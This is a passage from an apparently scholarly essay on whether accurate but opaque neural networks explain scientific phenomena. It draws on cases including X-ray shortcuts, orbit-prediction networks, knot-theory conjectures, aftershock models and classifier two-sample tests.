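This seems too hopeful. Suppose someone proved that a network's true error is, with high probability, at most 8%. The "worst case" in such theorems includes an unlucky draw of training examples and often any possible source of data. But like the bounds in the section on theory, these theorems usually apply only to new cases from the same source as the training examples. If a shortcut predicts the answer in cases from that source, the theorem holds equally for a network that uses the shortcut.

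Two networks could diagnose a lung disease from X-rays in different ways, one by responding to the lungs and the other by responding to the patient's position, since sick patients are more often lying down. If each misdiagnoses 5% of patients in every hospital, both satisfy the bound. But on a ward where every patient lies in the same position, the first might still misdiagnose 5%, while the second could do no better than chance.

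*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) discusses patient positioning as a possible real example. In a study of COVID-19 X-rays, positioning was consistently related to the diagnosis in both datasets, so testing a network trained on one dataset against the other would not reveal that it relied on positioning. Similarly, in the asthma case, patients with asthma did die less often under the care they were getting, so an excellent bound for those data would have been correct. The prediction would fail only once doctors acted on it and changed that care.

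A theorem could also cover a whole family of sources. If the family included wards where all patients lie in the same position, the theorem would exclude the network that relies on positioning. But to think of including such wards, somebody would need to know something about X-rays, which no theory of deep learning provides.

So the missing theory is not the main reason that a single network fails to explain the phenomenon. Räz and Beisbart allow that we might understand one network's success without a general theory. A different kind of theory could still help, by predicting which of two equally good features training will favor.

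Another part of their argument seems right. Sullivan could say that reliance on a shortcut is just a case of link uncertainty. Räz and Beisbart answer that which features a network combines, and how, is a fact about the network itself, so we can't neatly separate link uncertainty from ignorance of the model. Suppose doctors tend to put a ruler beside the moles that worry them. No amount of medical knowledge about moles and cancer would connect the skin-cancer network to cancer if the network was responding to the rulers. To find out whether it was, someone has to study the network, by looking inside it or by testing it on photographs with the rulers removed.

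### Numbers that stand for nothing

Boge gives another reason why an accurate network may explain nothing, which has to do with the weights. Compare a network with the textbook equation for a mass on a spring that gradually comes to rest:

d²x/dt² + γ dx/dt + ω²x = 0

Here x is the position of the mass, γ depends on friction, and ω depends on the stiffness of the spring and the size of the mass. A physicist who fits γ and ω to measurements learns something about the friction and the spring. If x is instead the amount by which an animal population differs from its usual size, the meanings of γ and ω change too.

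When we reinterpret the inputs of the nine-constant network, by contrast, we learn nothing about what its weights stand for. Training sets the weights to whatever values make the outputs right, and the predictions can succeed without anyone giving the weights a meaning. Boge therefore calls such models instrumental.

He compares them to the Rydberg formula of 1888, which gives the wavelengths λ of the light that hydrogen emits:

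1/λ = R(1/n₁² − 1/n₂²)

With n₁ = 2, n₂ = 3 and the measured constant R, the formula gives a wavelength of 656 nanometers, the red line in hydrogen's spectrum. The formula is very accurate, but physicists couldn't use it to explain the lines until Niels Bohr proposed a model of the atom in which n₁ and n₂ label an electron's orbits. By contrast, Schelling's checkerboard is unrealistic, but its coins, squares and moves all stand for something, so we can use them to reason about cities.

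Boge thinks scientists can still get from a network to a mechanism in three steps. Before training, they decide what the inputs and outputs mean. After training, they work out what the network as a whole represents. Then they use other knowledge to connect what it represents to a mechanism.

In particle physics, for example, researchers first turn electrical signals from a detector into tracks, energies and types of particles. They train a network on simulated collisions, labeling those that produce a hypothetical particle "signal" and the rest "background". If the two groups are equally large and training succeeds, an output of s means such a collision is s/(1 − s) times as likely under "signal" as under "background", so an output of 0.8 means it is 4 times as likely. If the real data contain more signal-like collisions than background alone would produce, physicists may infer that the particle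 exists. Most of the explanation comes from the theory they used to label the simulations.

Boge is right that single weights don't stand for anything, but combinations of a network's internal values may, as the cyclone features in GraphCast suggest. He replies that a model "inside" the network does not really exist until a scientist constructs it by interpreting the network. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart adds that the network must also use the explanatory quantity to make its predictions, a condition Boge leaves out.

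### Asking an orbit network about gravity

Planetary orbits are a good test of these ideas because we know the explanation. Newton explained Kepler's ellipses by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues found that a network could predict orbits accurately and still imply a nonsensical law of gravity.

A network with 109 million weights was trained to predict the next positions of planets in simulated solar systems. The simulations covered 10 million systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded positions at regular intervals of a week or six months. Each coordinate was divided into 7,000 bins about 2 million kilometers wide. On new solar systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

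Vafa and colleagues looked for Newton's law in how the network generalizes from a few examples. They reasoned that people reveal what they believe about a subject in the same way. They did not look in the weights, which are hard to interpret and may not show how a network behaves on new tasks. In Newton's theory, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities make up the state of a solar system, which determines everything that happens next. The researchers invented 100 quantities that depend only on this state. For each quantity, they took a fresh copy of the network, trained it further on 100 examples, and had it predict the quantity for other orbits.

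A network that generalizes according to Newton's laws should give similar answers for orbits in similar states. This network often gave different answers for orbits in nearly the same state and similar answers for orbits in very different states. For comparison, the researchers used simple models given the true state directly.

They then tested the network on gravity itself by training it further to output the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the correct force at 1% of the points. Its predictions at the other points were poor. A very simple method that looked up the two most similar known states did well with the same number of examples, so the examples were enough for a method that had the right information.

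Finally, they trained the network on the strength of the force in about 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five separate samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

This formula does not contain the distance, although doubling the distance should cut the force to a quarter. Its value always lies between about 0.54 and 1, so the force could never double. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true state, the search found Newton's law in all five samples. They also trained a new network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, in case very light planets had made the problem too hard, but the resulting formula was wrong again.

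Part of the failure came from how the network received the positions. Each bin began as an unrelated list of random numbers, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were neighbors. Liu and colleagues, who later found Kepler-like and Newton-like networks, examined the original network and found that it had learned this only roughly. A circular orbit represented by these lists looked like four fuzzy clouds of points, and such imprecise positions make it hard to compute a force that depends on distance.

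Liu and colleagues fixed this by using ordinary coordinates and adding a little noise to the past positions during training to keep small errors from building up. Their networks predicted orbits better, but only the Newton-like ones represented the forces almost perfectly. Networks can therefore represent Newton's forces, but the experiment shows that they can make excellent predictions of orbits without doing so.

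This case is awkward for Sullivan. The data came straight from Newton's equations, and the researchers knew what the inputs and outputs meant and what causes the orbits. She could say that the link was still missing, because the relationships in the network did not match those in the solar system. But the researchers discovered the mismatch only by studying the network.

### Understanding in pieces

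The orbit network might understand something about planets under the definition in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026). A system has "systematic understanding" of a property of its target if it contains an internal model that captures real regularities, has a stable connection to the target, and makes reliable predictions from that model. A regularity is real if some description of it is shorter than a list of all the data and can be used to predict better than chance.

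The orbit network seems to do well on this test. Its weights take up about a seventieth of the space needed to store the 20 billion coordinates it was trained on, and it predicts orbits in solar systems that were not in its training data.

Freeborn argues that deep networks often have such understanding, but that it is usually fractured. The networks' internal variables tend not to match the natural variables of the subject, such as mass and force. Their success often comes from many pieces that each work locally, with few general principles uniting them. This would explain why the same network can seem very good at one task and very bad at a closely related one.

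Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They trained networks on the moves of millions of games, and the networks' top choice for the next move was legal at least about 90% of the time. But when the researchers trained a network further to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places while getting the legal moves exactly right. The network had kept enough information about the board to determine the legal moves, but not the whole position.

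Freeborn's definition makes it easier to say what networks can do, but he asks whether the network understands, while Sullivan asks whether people can understand something by using the network. Freeborn also says that meeting his definition isn't enough for the strongest kinds of scientific understanding, such as knowing the mechanism behind a phenomenon. For example, someone could use the orbit network to make excellent predictions and still know nothing about gravity.

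### A faithful description of a perfect predictor

Researchers already use many kinds of post-hoc explanation, from saliency maps to detailed accounts of a network's internal steps. Even if a network predicts a phenomenon reliably and an explanation correctly describes what the network does, the explanation may not describe the phenomenon. Better tools for looking inside networks may therefore not solve the problem.

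Oh and Jin argue that an explanation of how a network makes its predictions doesn't necessarily explain the phenomenon, even if the predictions and the explanation are both perfect. We check the network's reliability by comparing its outputs with what happens in the world, and the explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the network. Neither check compares the inside of the network with the mechanism behind the phenomenon.

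Our two small networks for the exclusive or illustrate this. Suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up. Both networks predict perfectly whether the lamp is on. Faithful explanations would describe one network as counting and the other as subtracting. The circuit does neither, because two wires run between the switches and current reaches the lamp only when both switches connect to the same wire. An electrician who had not seen the wiring could not work it out from the two explanations.

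Real cases are often easier. In the study of COVID-19 X-rays, Alex DeGrave and colleagues used saliency methods and found that their networks relied partly on the letters that mark the left or right side of an image. They confirmed this by swapping the markers between images, which changed the outputs far more than swapping random patches. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. But the saliency maps highlighted the letters in the same way as the lungs, so the researchers needed to know what radiologists look for to tell which was the mistake.

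Oh and Jin explain what evidence would help when a shortcut works in every available hospital. Researchers could edit an image to add signs of disease without changing the patient's position, or find a ward where all patients are in the same position. Either way, they would need to know something about the disease or the hospitals that they had not learned from the network or its explanation.

Oh and Jin still see a use for post-hoc explanations, which can suggest how-possibly accounts. Scientists can take such an account seriously if it fits other knowledge or can be tested. Oh and Jin also say that scientists rarely publish a claim about a mechanism based only on a network and a post-hoc explanation of it.

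Scientific theories have the same problem, since different theories can fit the same data. Physicists prefer Newton's law of gravitation to a more complicated rival partly because it is simple and also covers tides and falling objects. They can judge its simplicity and scope because someone has written the law down. A scientist with only an accurate network has no stated theory to compare with its rivals.

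### When a network contains an explanation

Beisbart, who earlier wrote with Räz against Sullivan, has since looked for a middle position. He considers scientists who train an ordinary network without building in much knowledge of the subject. If the network correctly predicts a thunderstorm, he asks, under what conditions would the scientists understand why the storm occurred?

They need an explanation that is correct, or at least fits the main facts. They must also accept it, have good reasons for doing so, and be able to reason with it, for instance about what would have happened in drier air. Beisbart takes these conditions from several philosophical accounts of understanding, so his conclusion doesn't depend on any one of them.

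The difficulty comes with the explanation itself. We can write a network's prediction as an argument:

- The temperature, pressure and other conditions have certain values now.
- The atmosphere changes as the network's function f describes.
- Therefore, there will be a thunderstorm.

The second statement may be true, but it doesn't obviously contain a law, a cause or a mechanism. For a conventional weather simulation, we could replace such a statement with more informative ones, including the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids in general. A network contains an explanation, in Beisbart's sense, if we could break f down in a similar way. It may well contain one, but scientists usually can't tell, and then they have no explanation to accept or reason with.

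In halfway cases, scientists might have good reason to think that a network contains the right explanation without knowing what it is, much as we can trust that a friend knows where a party is without knowing ourselves. If one network predicted an extremely wide range of phenomena, it would plausibly have picked up the underlying laws. Beisbart thinks that current networks predict too narrow a range to support this inference. The orbit network covered millions of solar systems but failed when the task changed from predicting positions to predicting forces.

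Scientists can also learn about causes by experimenting with a model. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger discuss a random forest (a machine-learning model, but not a neural network) trained on data about the global temperature and the influences on it. The model reproduced the observed warming when its inputs included human influences such as greenhouse gases, but not when researchers left them out. If it represents the climate accurately enough, this is evidence that humans caused at least part of the warming. Beisbart accepts that models contribute to understanding in this way, but much of the explanation comes from the scientists themselves.

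### Building theory into the network

Researchers can make a network more explanatory by building knowledge of the subject into its design. Beisbart discusses a network that Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained on observations of the solar system. They designed certain parts of it to represent the forces between pairs of bodies, and they assumed Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) and third law (two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other). After training, they applied symbolic regression to these forces and obtained Newton's law of gravitation. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", since the researchers knew what the parts of the network meant only because they had designed them that way.

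Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, takes a more favorable view of such designs. He agrees with Boge that a generic network doesn't represent its subject the way scientific models usually do. Scientists can reason with the parts of an ordinary model, but they can only run a generic network and accept or reject its output. Discovering afterwards that the network uses some meaningful quantity mainly helps explain the network.

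In his proposal, basing a network's design on theory gives its structure an indirect meaning. When researchers choose a design because it fits what they know about a subject, they have some reason to expect that what the network learns will match a general structure in the world. This reason can be mistaken, but it supports that expectation better than accurate predictions alone would, and it doesn't require researchers to interpret every weight.

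The design can be much less specific than that of Lemos and colleagues. Liu and colleagues got a network to represent forces just by limiting it to the planet's last two positions. They chose two because, in Newton's mechanics, a planet's present position and velocity determine its path around the sun, and two positions close together in time are enough to estimate both. They did not build in any masses or forces, but they knew from Newton's theory that two positions should be enough.

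Oh and Jin would say that in such cases the structure comes from the researchers' assumptions, and that the network can still work quite differently from the phenomenon at levels of detail those assumptions don't fix. That is true, but the network can also learn things the researchers didn't build into it. Newton's second and third laws don't specify how gravity changes with distance, and Lemos and colleagues did not give their network the masses of the planets. The network learned both from the observations. Symbolic regression then turned what it had learned about distance into a short formula, which anyone can check against astronomical observations without using the network.

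## Finding a general hypothesis with a network and justifying it by other means

Duede thinks that scientists often use networks as Lemos and colleagues did, to find a hypothesis they can then justify by other means. He argues that in such cases the network's opacity has no bearing on whether they should believe the hypothesis.

### Having an idea and having reasons for it

Duede's contrast between the contexts of discovery and justification goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who drew it in 1938. It separates how somebody arrives at an idea from the reasons for accepting it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because of how benzene reacts and scatters X-rays, and they can judge that evidence without understanding how a daydream produced the idea.

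Some philosophers, including Larry Laudan, also separate having an idea from deciding to pursue it. A reason to pursue a hypothesis can be much weaker than a reason to believe it, because pursuing a false hypothesis wastes only the time spent on it. Duede doubts that a network's good track record can justify treating its outputs as findings, but he thinks it is enough for choosing what to work on.

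In the procedure he describes, scientists suppose that two sets of quantities are related. They collect data on both, train a network to predict one set from the other, and study how the network behaves. They use the results to formulate a hypothesis, which they then justify by other means. He gives two examples, which had very different outcomes.

### A guess about knots

The signature of a knot is a whole number that mathematicians can calculate from a surface whose edge is the knot. For most knots, the surrounding space also has a natural curved geometry, called hyperbolic, with a definite volume and other measurements. The signature and these measurements belong to different branches of mathematics. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) guessed that the geometry would predict the signature. The mathematicians made this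 guess themselves and also chose about a dozen geometric measurements. They calculated these and the signature for millions of knots using conventional software.

Next they trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 units. On its test set, it was 78% accurate (guessing gives 25%) and never off by more than 2. This step depended entirely on the network, but the researchers didn't need to know how it worked, because they only needed a reason to keep going. They would have learned less from a failure because, as Davies and colleagues point out, a pattern can exist and still be too complicated for a given network to learn.

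They then measured how sensitive the network was to each input xᵢ, using the average size of the slope of the loss L over all the knots in a dataset:

rᵢ = average of |∂L/∂xᵢ|

Three inputs stood out. They describe the surface of a tube around the knot, which becomes a flat parallelogram when cut open. One side goes once around the tube, and the other runs once along the knot. Two of the inputs were the real and imaginary parts of μ, a complex number that gives the length and direction of the first side. The third was λ, the length of the second side.

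Someone might object that this step required interpreting the network. Duede replies that it concerned only the inputs, whose meaning everyone knew, and that the researchers could instead have tried different combinations of inputs. With 12 inputs, there are only 220 sets of three. The researchers also didn't have to accept the slopes without checking them, because a second network that received only these three inputs was about as accurate as the first.

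The mathematicians combined the three numbers into a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ) = λ Re(μ)/|μ|²

Here K is the knot and Re means the real part. The natural slope measures how far the parallelogram leans, and is zero when the parallelogram is a rectangle. The signature, σ(K), turned out to be roughly half the slope. For the stevedore knot, λ is about 3.93 and μ about 0.72 + 1.02i, so the slope is about 1.83 and half of it is 0.91. Signatures of knots are always even, and the nearest even number is 0, which is the stevedore knot's signature. For the more complicated knot 12a52, half the slope is −9.3. The nearest even number is −10, but the signature is −8.

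A linear model that used only the slope was also right 78% of the time. At this point the researchers could have deleted the network, because the slope captured everything it had learned about the signature. They conjectured that there are constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

where vol(K) is the volume of the space around the knot. Several large datasets supported this. The researchers then tried to break it by generating almost 36,000 knots of a special kind from braids, and found counterexamples. A high score on randomly generated knots had given no warning of them.

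A companion paper by Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, shows why no bound of this form can work. Adding q full twists to three strands of a suitable knot that run side by side in the same direction changes the slope by about −9q and 2σ by about −8q, while the volume stays below a fixed limit. After 1,000 full twists, the slope and 2σ differ by about 1,000, and more twists make the gap arbitrarily large.

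The corrected statement is a theorem. There is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c vol(K)/inj(K)³

The new quantity, inj(K), is the injectivity radius, which is roughly the largest radius at which a ball around any point outside the tube doesn't overlap itself. Heavy twisting creates a very short loop in the space around the knot, which makes inj(K) small and the bound large enough to allow for the gap. The injectivity radius was also among the inputs the network was most sensitive to, so the network may have helped a little here too.

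The proof cuts the space around the knot into tetrahedra. Because their size depends on the injectivity radius, their number is at most a constant times vol(K)/inj(K)³. Within them, the mathematicians build a surface whose edge is the knot and whose complexity is limited by the number of tetrahedra. An older theorem then shows that the signature is about half the slope, with an error limited by the surface's complexity. This argument doesn't depend on the network or its data. But it shows only that some constant c works. The suggestion that 0.3 is large enough rests on calculated examples, which needed at most about 0.234.

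### Did the mathematicians need a network?

Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, breaks the knot project into 11 steps and finds that machine learning mattered in only two of them: seeing that the signature was predictable, and narrowing the inputs to three. He thinks conventional statistics would probably have been enough. He sees little reason to use a network with 200,000 weights when there were a dozen inputs, only three of them relevant, and the relationship was simple. He also notes that the work became famous because it used AI, which gave everyone involved an incentive to emphasize AI's role.

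If Davis is right, Duede's claim about justification is even safer, since the theorem's proof does not depend on the network and its discovery did not essentially depend on it either. But the case would then give little support to Duede's further claim that networks let scientists make breakthroughs far beyond what they could manage without them. However, it is easier to see that a simple method would work after somebody has defined the slope. Davies and colleagues were surprised that people had overlooked such a simple connection in a heavily studied field.

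The same project produced another theorem, for which the network was harder to replace. Mathematicians associate certain pairs of permutations with both a graph and a short polynomial, and according to a conjecture about 40 years old, the graph determines the polynomial. Some of the graphs have 362,880 nodes, so they are hard to grasp intuitively. The network's predictions were especially sensitive to parts of the graph rich in one type of edge, which the mathematicians had not expected. This led them to split each graph into two parts and prove a formula for calculating the polynomial from those parts. Davis accepts that ordinary statistics would not have done as well here, but stresses how much the researchers already knew. They had designed the network to resemble known methods of calculating the polynomials, and its accuracy rose sharply when they gave it a part of the graph that earlier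 work had suggested.

### Aftershocks and a model with two constants

Duede's other example is about earthquakes. A large earthquake changes the stress in the surrounding rock, which can set off aftershocks. Seismologists often predict where the aftershocks will occur from the change in Coulomb stress, which combines the force pushing a fault to slip with the force clamping it shut.

In 2018, DeVries, Viégas and colleagues tried a network instead in *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*. They divided the regions around 199 earthquakes into cells 5 kilometers across. The network used the stress changes in a cell to predict whether an aftershock would occur there within a year. It scored 0.85 on the ranking measure used for the pneumonia networks, where guessing scores 0.5, while Coulomb stress scored 0.58.

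The researchers then compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities. Three simple measures of stress, including the maximum change in shear stress, accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Duede concludes that an opaque network led geophysicists to a better theory. They could justify the theory in the usual ways, by its fit with physical principles, its help in explaining aftershocks and its better predictions.

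Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, showed that a far simpler model predicts equally well. They replaced the whole network with a single unit that has one weight and one bias:

Pr(aftershock) = 1/(1 + e^(−(β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ x)))

Here x is the sum of the sizes of the six stress changes in a cell. They also tried a model that left out stress and used only the distance from the rupture and the average slip, meaning how far the two sides of the fault moved past each other.

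| Model | Constants fitted to the data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Coulomb stress | none | 0.58 |
| Network of DeVries and colleagues | 13,451 | 0.85 |
| One unit, one measure of stress | 2 | 0.85 |
| One unit, distance and slip | 3 | 0.86 |

The last model is easy to interpret. Its output falls below 0.5 at about 24 kilometers from the rupture if the fault slipped by 1 meter, and at about 49 kilometers if it slipped by 4 meters. These outputs are not probabilities, because training used equal numbers of cells with and without aftershocks. Only about 5% of the cells with outputs above 0.5 had an aftershock, and the large network did no better.

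A later article, *Forecasting aftershocks* (Mignan 2019), argues that nobody should have expected a deep network to help, because such networks are useful for images and other data with many raw inputs. Even the small images of digits have hundreds of pixels, while the aftershock network received a table with 12 columns, and six of those columns were the other six with their signs reversed.

The network had not discovered the new measures, although Duede writes that geophysicists had not considered them relevant. Meade, DeVries and colleagues (2017), in *What Is Better Than Coulomb Failure Stress?*, had already compared 38 measures of stress without a deep network and found maximum shear stress among the best. Several of these researchers later worked on the network paper.

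### What was left of the lesson

Another critic told Nature, which had published the network paper, that data leakage had spoiled the paper's tests. According to Towards Data Science's *Stand Up for Best Practices*, the journal saw no need for a correction because the researchers mainly wanted insight into nature and cared less about the algorithm's design. This defense is close to Duede's argument, and it works only if evidence other than the disputed tests supports the insight. The earlier comparison of stress measures provided some. Mignan and Broccardo's result also helps, because a model with two constants can hardly memorize leaked answers.

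Later studies support one part of the lesson, that Coulomb stress, as seismologists usually calculate it, is a poor guide to where aftershocks occur. In *Is Coulomb Stress the Best Choice for Aftershock Forecasting?*, Sharma, Hainzl and colleagues (2020) tested it under more realistic assumptions about the rock and the faults, and simple measures of stress still did better. Those simple measures also did better than the model based on distance and slip at estimating the number of aftershocks in each place. *Aftershocks in stress shadows are inconsistent with modeled static Coulomb stress changes* (2025) examined aftershocks in areas where falling Coulomb stress should have suppressed them.

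It is much less clear that the favored measures show what causes aftershocks. The maximum change in shear stress is never negative and tends to be largest near the rupture. Aftershocks are also most common near the rupture, so a measure that mostly reflects distance from the rupture could predict them well whatever causes them.

Terakawa, Matsu'ura and Noda also object on physical grounds in *Elastic strain energy and pore-fluid pressure control of aftershocks*. Earthquakes release energy stored in strained rock, so the existing stress matters, and a mainshock can relieve it in some places. The maximum change in shear stress ignores the existing stress and implies that aftershocks become more likely everywhere. They attribute this to the network's training data, which contained only the stress changes caused by the mainshock.

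Terakawa and colleagues proposed a measure that includes the earlier stress and the pressure of fluids in the rock, and tested it on 12,175 aftershocks of the 1992 Landers earthquake in California. It scored 0.759, compared with 0.686 for the maximum change in shear stress and 0.667 for Coulomb stress. But this was a single earthquake, and the higher score came from the fluid pressure, without which the new measure scored 0.682. They estimated the change in pressure partly from earthquakes in the year after the mainshock, the same period as the aftershocks they were explaining, so their result is not a forecast.

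*Towards improving the spatial testability of aftershock forecast models* (Khawaja, Maleki Asayesh and colleagues, 2023) reports that tests on artificial data reveal flaws in the ranking score itself as a way of evaluating aftershock forecasts.

Duede was right that the network's opacity would not matter, because nobody in this dispute needed to know what its 13,451 weights were doing. But the network did not contribute the profound new understanding he credits it with, and the theory it was supposed to improve is still disputed.

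### Proofs written by AI systems

In Duede's examples, people supply the justification after a network has helped them form a hypothesis. In 2026, AI systems themselves began producing proofs of famous conjectures. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. OpenAI released the proof with a version for the proof checker Lean.

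A unique game is a set of variables linked by constraints. Each constraint connects two variables, and for any value of one it allows exactly one value of the other. If all the constraints can hold at once, it is easy to find a solution by trying each value of one variable and using the constraints to work out the rest. According to the conjecture, the problem becomes very hard when a few constraints must fail. If each variable has enough possible values, even distinguishing games where 99% of the constraints can hold from games where at most 1% can would be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The same would be true for percentages as close to 100 and 0 as one likes.

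A proof written by an AI system does not fit neatly into the context of discovery, because the proof is itself the justification. The system's opacity still does no harm, since a proof, unlike a predicted protein structure, can be checked line by line without knowing where it came from. In Lean, a small core program checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. It applies the same rules whether a mathematician or a network wrote the proof, so the check does not depend on the network's reliability.

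Lean cannot check that the formal statement matches what people mean by the conjecture. For example, according to the knot theorem, there is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot, the inequality holds. Someone could easily write by accident that for every hyperbolic knot there is a constant c such that the inequality holds. This is trivially true, because we could choose a large enough c for each knot separately. Lean would accept a correct proof of it, but we would learn nothing from the proof about signatures and slopes.

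So people still have to read the formal statement and every definition it uses. For the Unique Games Conjecture, these include the definitions of "game" and "NP-hard". Checking the statement and definitions is usually far less work than reading the proof, and other specialists can repeat the check. It is easiest when mathematicians have agreed on the exact wording of a conjecture for years, and harder when the theorem is about something new.

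### What a search can miss

One objection to Duede is that a network influences which hypotheses scientists pursue, and an opaque network does so in ways they may not notice. In the aftershock research, for example, the network received only the stress changes from the mainshock, so it could never have drawn attention to the earlier stress or to fluid pressure. The knot researchers had a similar problem when their random samples supported a false conjecture, but they searched for unusual knots.

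Other ways of finding ideas are also biased, for example by fashion or a researcher's training. In mathematics, such a bias can delay a theorem but cannot make a proof invalid. It can do more damage in the empirical sciences, where scientists often accept a hypothesis partly because it is better than the known alternatives. If a network's bias leads everyone to overlook the best alternative, the accepted hypothesis will look stronger than it is. Duede's separation between discovery and justification is therefore less complete in seismology than in knot theory.

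A failed search can also mislead. If the knot network had scored 25%, the mathematicians might have given up on a connection that exists. They would have had to try other networks and other inputs before concluding anything, and they couldn't have learned from the weights whether these attempts were worthwhile.

### Sciences without proofs

Few sciences have anything as decisive as a proof. Most rely on experiments and new observations, which provide evidence of widely varying strength. A chemist who uses a network to choose a promising drug can make it and test it in the laboratory. Seismologists can't cause a large earthquake to test a theory of aftershocks, so they must wait for new earthquakes or reuse old records.

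Because records were reused, Duede's condition that the justification must be distinct from the discovery is less fully met. Mignan and Broccardo worked with the same data as DeVries and colleagues. Sharma and colleagues used 289 models of fault slip from the database that Mignan and Broccardo also used for distance and slip. These analyses don't rely on the network, but they aren't fully independent of the observations that suggested the hypothesis. A better test would fix the competing formulas now and compare them on future earthquakes.

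This limits the scope of Duede's argument but doesn't refute it. Using a network to find a hypothesis doesn't make the hypothesis less credible, but it doesn't provide the missing test either. If the only evidence for a general hypothesis is that a network predicted well, the network is part of the justification after all.

### Justified but not understood

A scientist may also have good reason to accept a result without understanding it. Boge and de Regt, in *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, describe this as discovery without understanding. Physicists have begun developing networks that search for unusual collisions without being trained to recognize a particular new particle. If one of these networks found something, further experiments might confirm that it was real, but nobody would have a theory of what it was.

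They also consider networks that develop useful concepts of their own. Raban Iten and colleagues trained a network to predict the motion of a simulated pendulum, forcing all its information through a layer with only a few units. These units came to represent the two constants for stiffness and friction in the pendulum's equation. The researchers recognized the constants because physicists already use them. If a network relied on a quantity that no physicist had thought of, people would have to work out what it meant before they could build a theory with it.

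Scientists have often had to wait for understanding. Astronomers knew for more than half a century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts before Einstein explained why, and they were right to accept the measurement in the meantime. The objection therefore doesn't show that scientists lack justification, although Boge and de Regt are right that understanding is a separate goal and that networks could widen the gap between justification and understanding.

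The knot project largely closed that gap. Davis rejects the idea that the network guided the mathematicians' intuition, because it gave them only a success rate and a list of important features. They came to understand the result by defining the slope, working out why the first conjecture failed for twisted knots, and constructing the surfaces in the proof. When an AI system writes a proof and Lean checks it, the proof can be justified before anyone has done this kind of work. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who spent years on the Unique Games Conjecture, said that the conjecture's proof introduces a completely new construction. Mathematicians can study that construction and perhaps use it elsewhere, even if they never learn how the AI system found it.

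## Testing a general hypothesis about the world with a network

Eye doctors cannot tell from a photograph of a retina whether it belongs to a man or a woman. To test the general hypothesis that men's and women's retinas nevertheless look different, researchers could train a network to sort the photographs by sex. If the network does better than guessing on new patients, the photographs must contain some difference between the sexes. The network's success is itself the evidence here, whereas in the knot research a proof eventually replaced the network. Its opacity still matters little, because the argument relies only on its accuracy on new patients.

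### Better than a coin

Statisticians call this a classifier two-sample test, and Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) describe it in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*. Researchers label each case with its group, shuffle the cases and split them into a training set and a test set. They train a classifier on the first set and measure its accuracy on the second. Then they calculate how likely that accuracy would be if the groups did not differ.

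The last step is the same for every network. Suppose the test set contains 1,000 photographs, half from each sex, and suppose men's and women's photographs do not differ. A photograph then carries no information about sex, so whatever rule the network follows, each answer has an even chance of being right. The number of right answers behaves like the number of heads in 1,000 coin tosses, with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of √(1,000 × ½ × ½), or about 15.8. If the network gets 550 right,

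z = (550 − 500)/15.8 ≈ 3.2

The probability of scoring at least this high by guessing is about 0.0008 (the one-sided p-value), which is strong evidence that the photographs differ.

The calculation doesn't use the network's weights, design or training. If someone deleted the network afterwards, the 550 right answers would still count as evidence, and another team could train a new network to check them.

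A poor network makes the test less likely to detect a real difference, but it doesn't cause more false alarms. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the probability of detection, which statisticians call power. If the network's expected accuracy is ½ + ε, the test set has n cases, and the researchers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, then

power ≈ Φ((ε√n − 0.82)/√(¼ − ε²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With 1,000 test cases, a network that is right 55% of the time detects the difference with a probability of about 94%. For a network that is right 51% of the time, the probability is only 16%, and it would need about 25,000 test cases to reach 94%. Researchers with limited data therefore have to compromise, since every case they use to train a better network is one fewer for the test.

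The network can be very small. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used one with a single hidden layer of 20 units to compare photographs of positive and negative facial expressions. With 201 test cases, it detected the difference in 99.7% of trials. When both groups contained the same mixture of expressions, it falsely detected one in 0.2% of trials.

The coin-toss calculation requires test cases that are new to the network and independent of one another, so leakage would invalidate the test. *Matching two-dimensional statistics does not certify three-dimensional transport in battery electrodes* (2026) describes networks trained to tell real images of a material from artificial ones. Neighboring parts of a scan look alike, so in one comparison the researchers took the training and test images from separate regions. As a check, they also had a network try to distinguish two parts of the same real scan, with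 a gap between them. It scored 0.50, which is chance level, as expected.

Some versions of the test use a score that doesn't follow the coin-toss formula. *Training Guarantees of Neural Network Classification Two-Sample Tests by Kernel Analysis* (2024), for example, uses the network's average output for one group minus its average output for the other. To find out how large a difference chance could produce, researchers shuffle the group labels many times and recalculate the score after each shuffle. The real score is significant at the usual 5% level if it is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones.

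### When the network finds nothing

Now suppose the network gets only 503 of the 1,000 photographs right. Its true accuracy is then probably below 53%, but men's and women's retinas could still differ in a way that another network, or the same one after more training, would detect.

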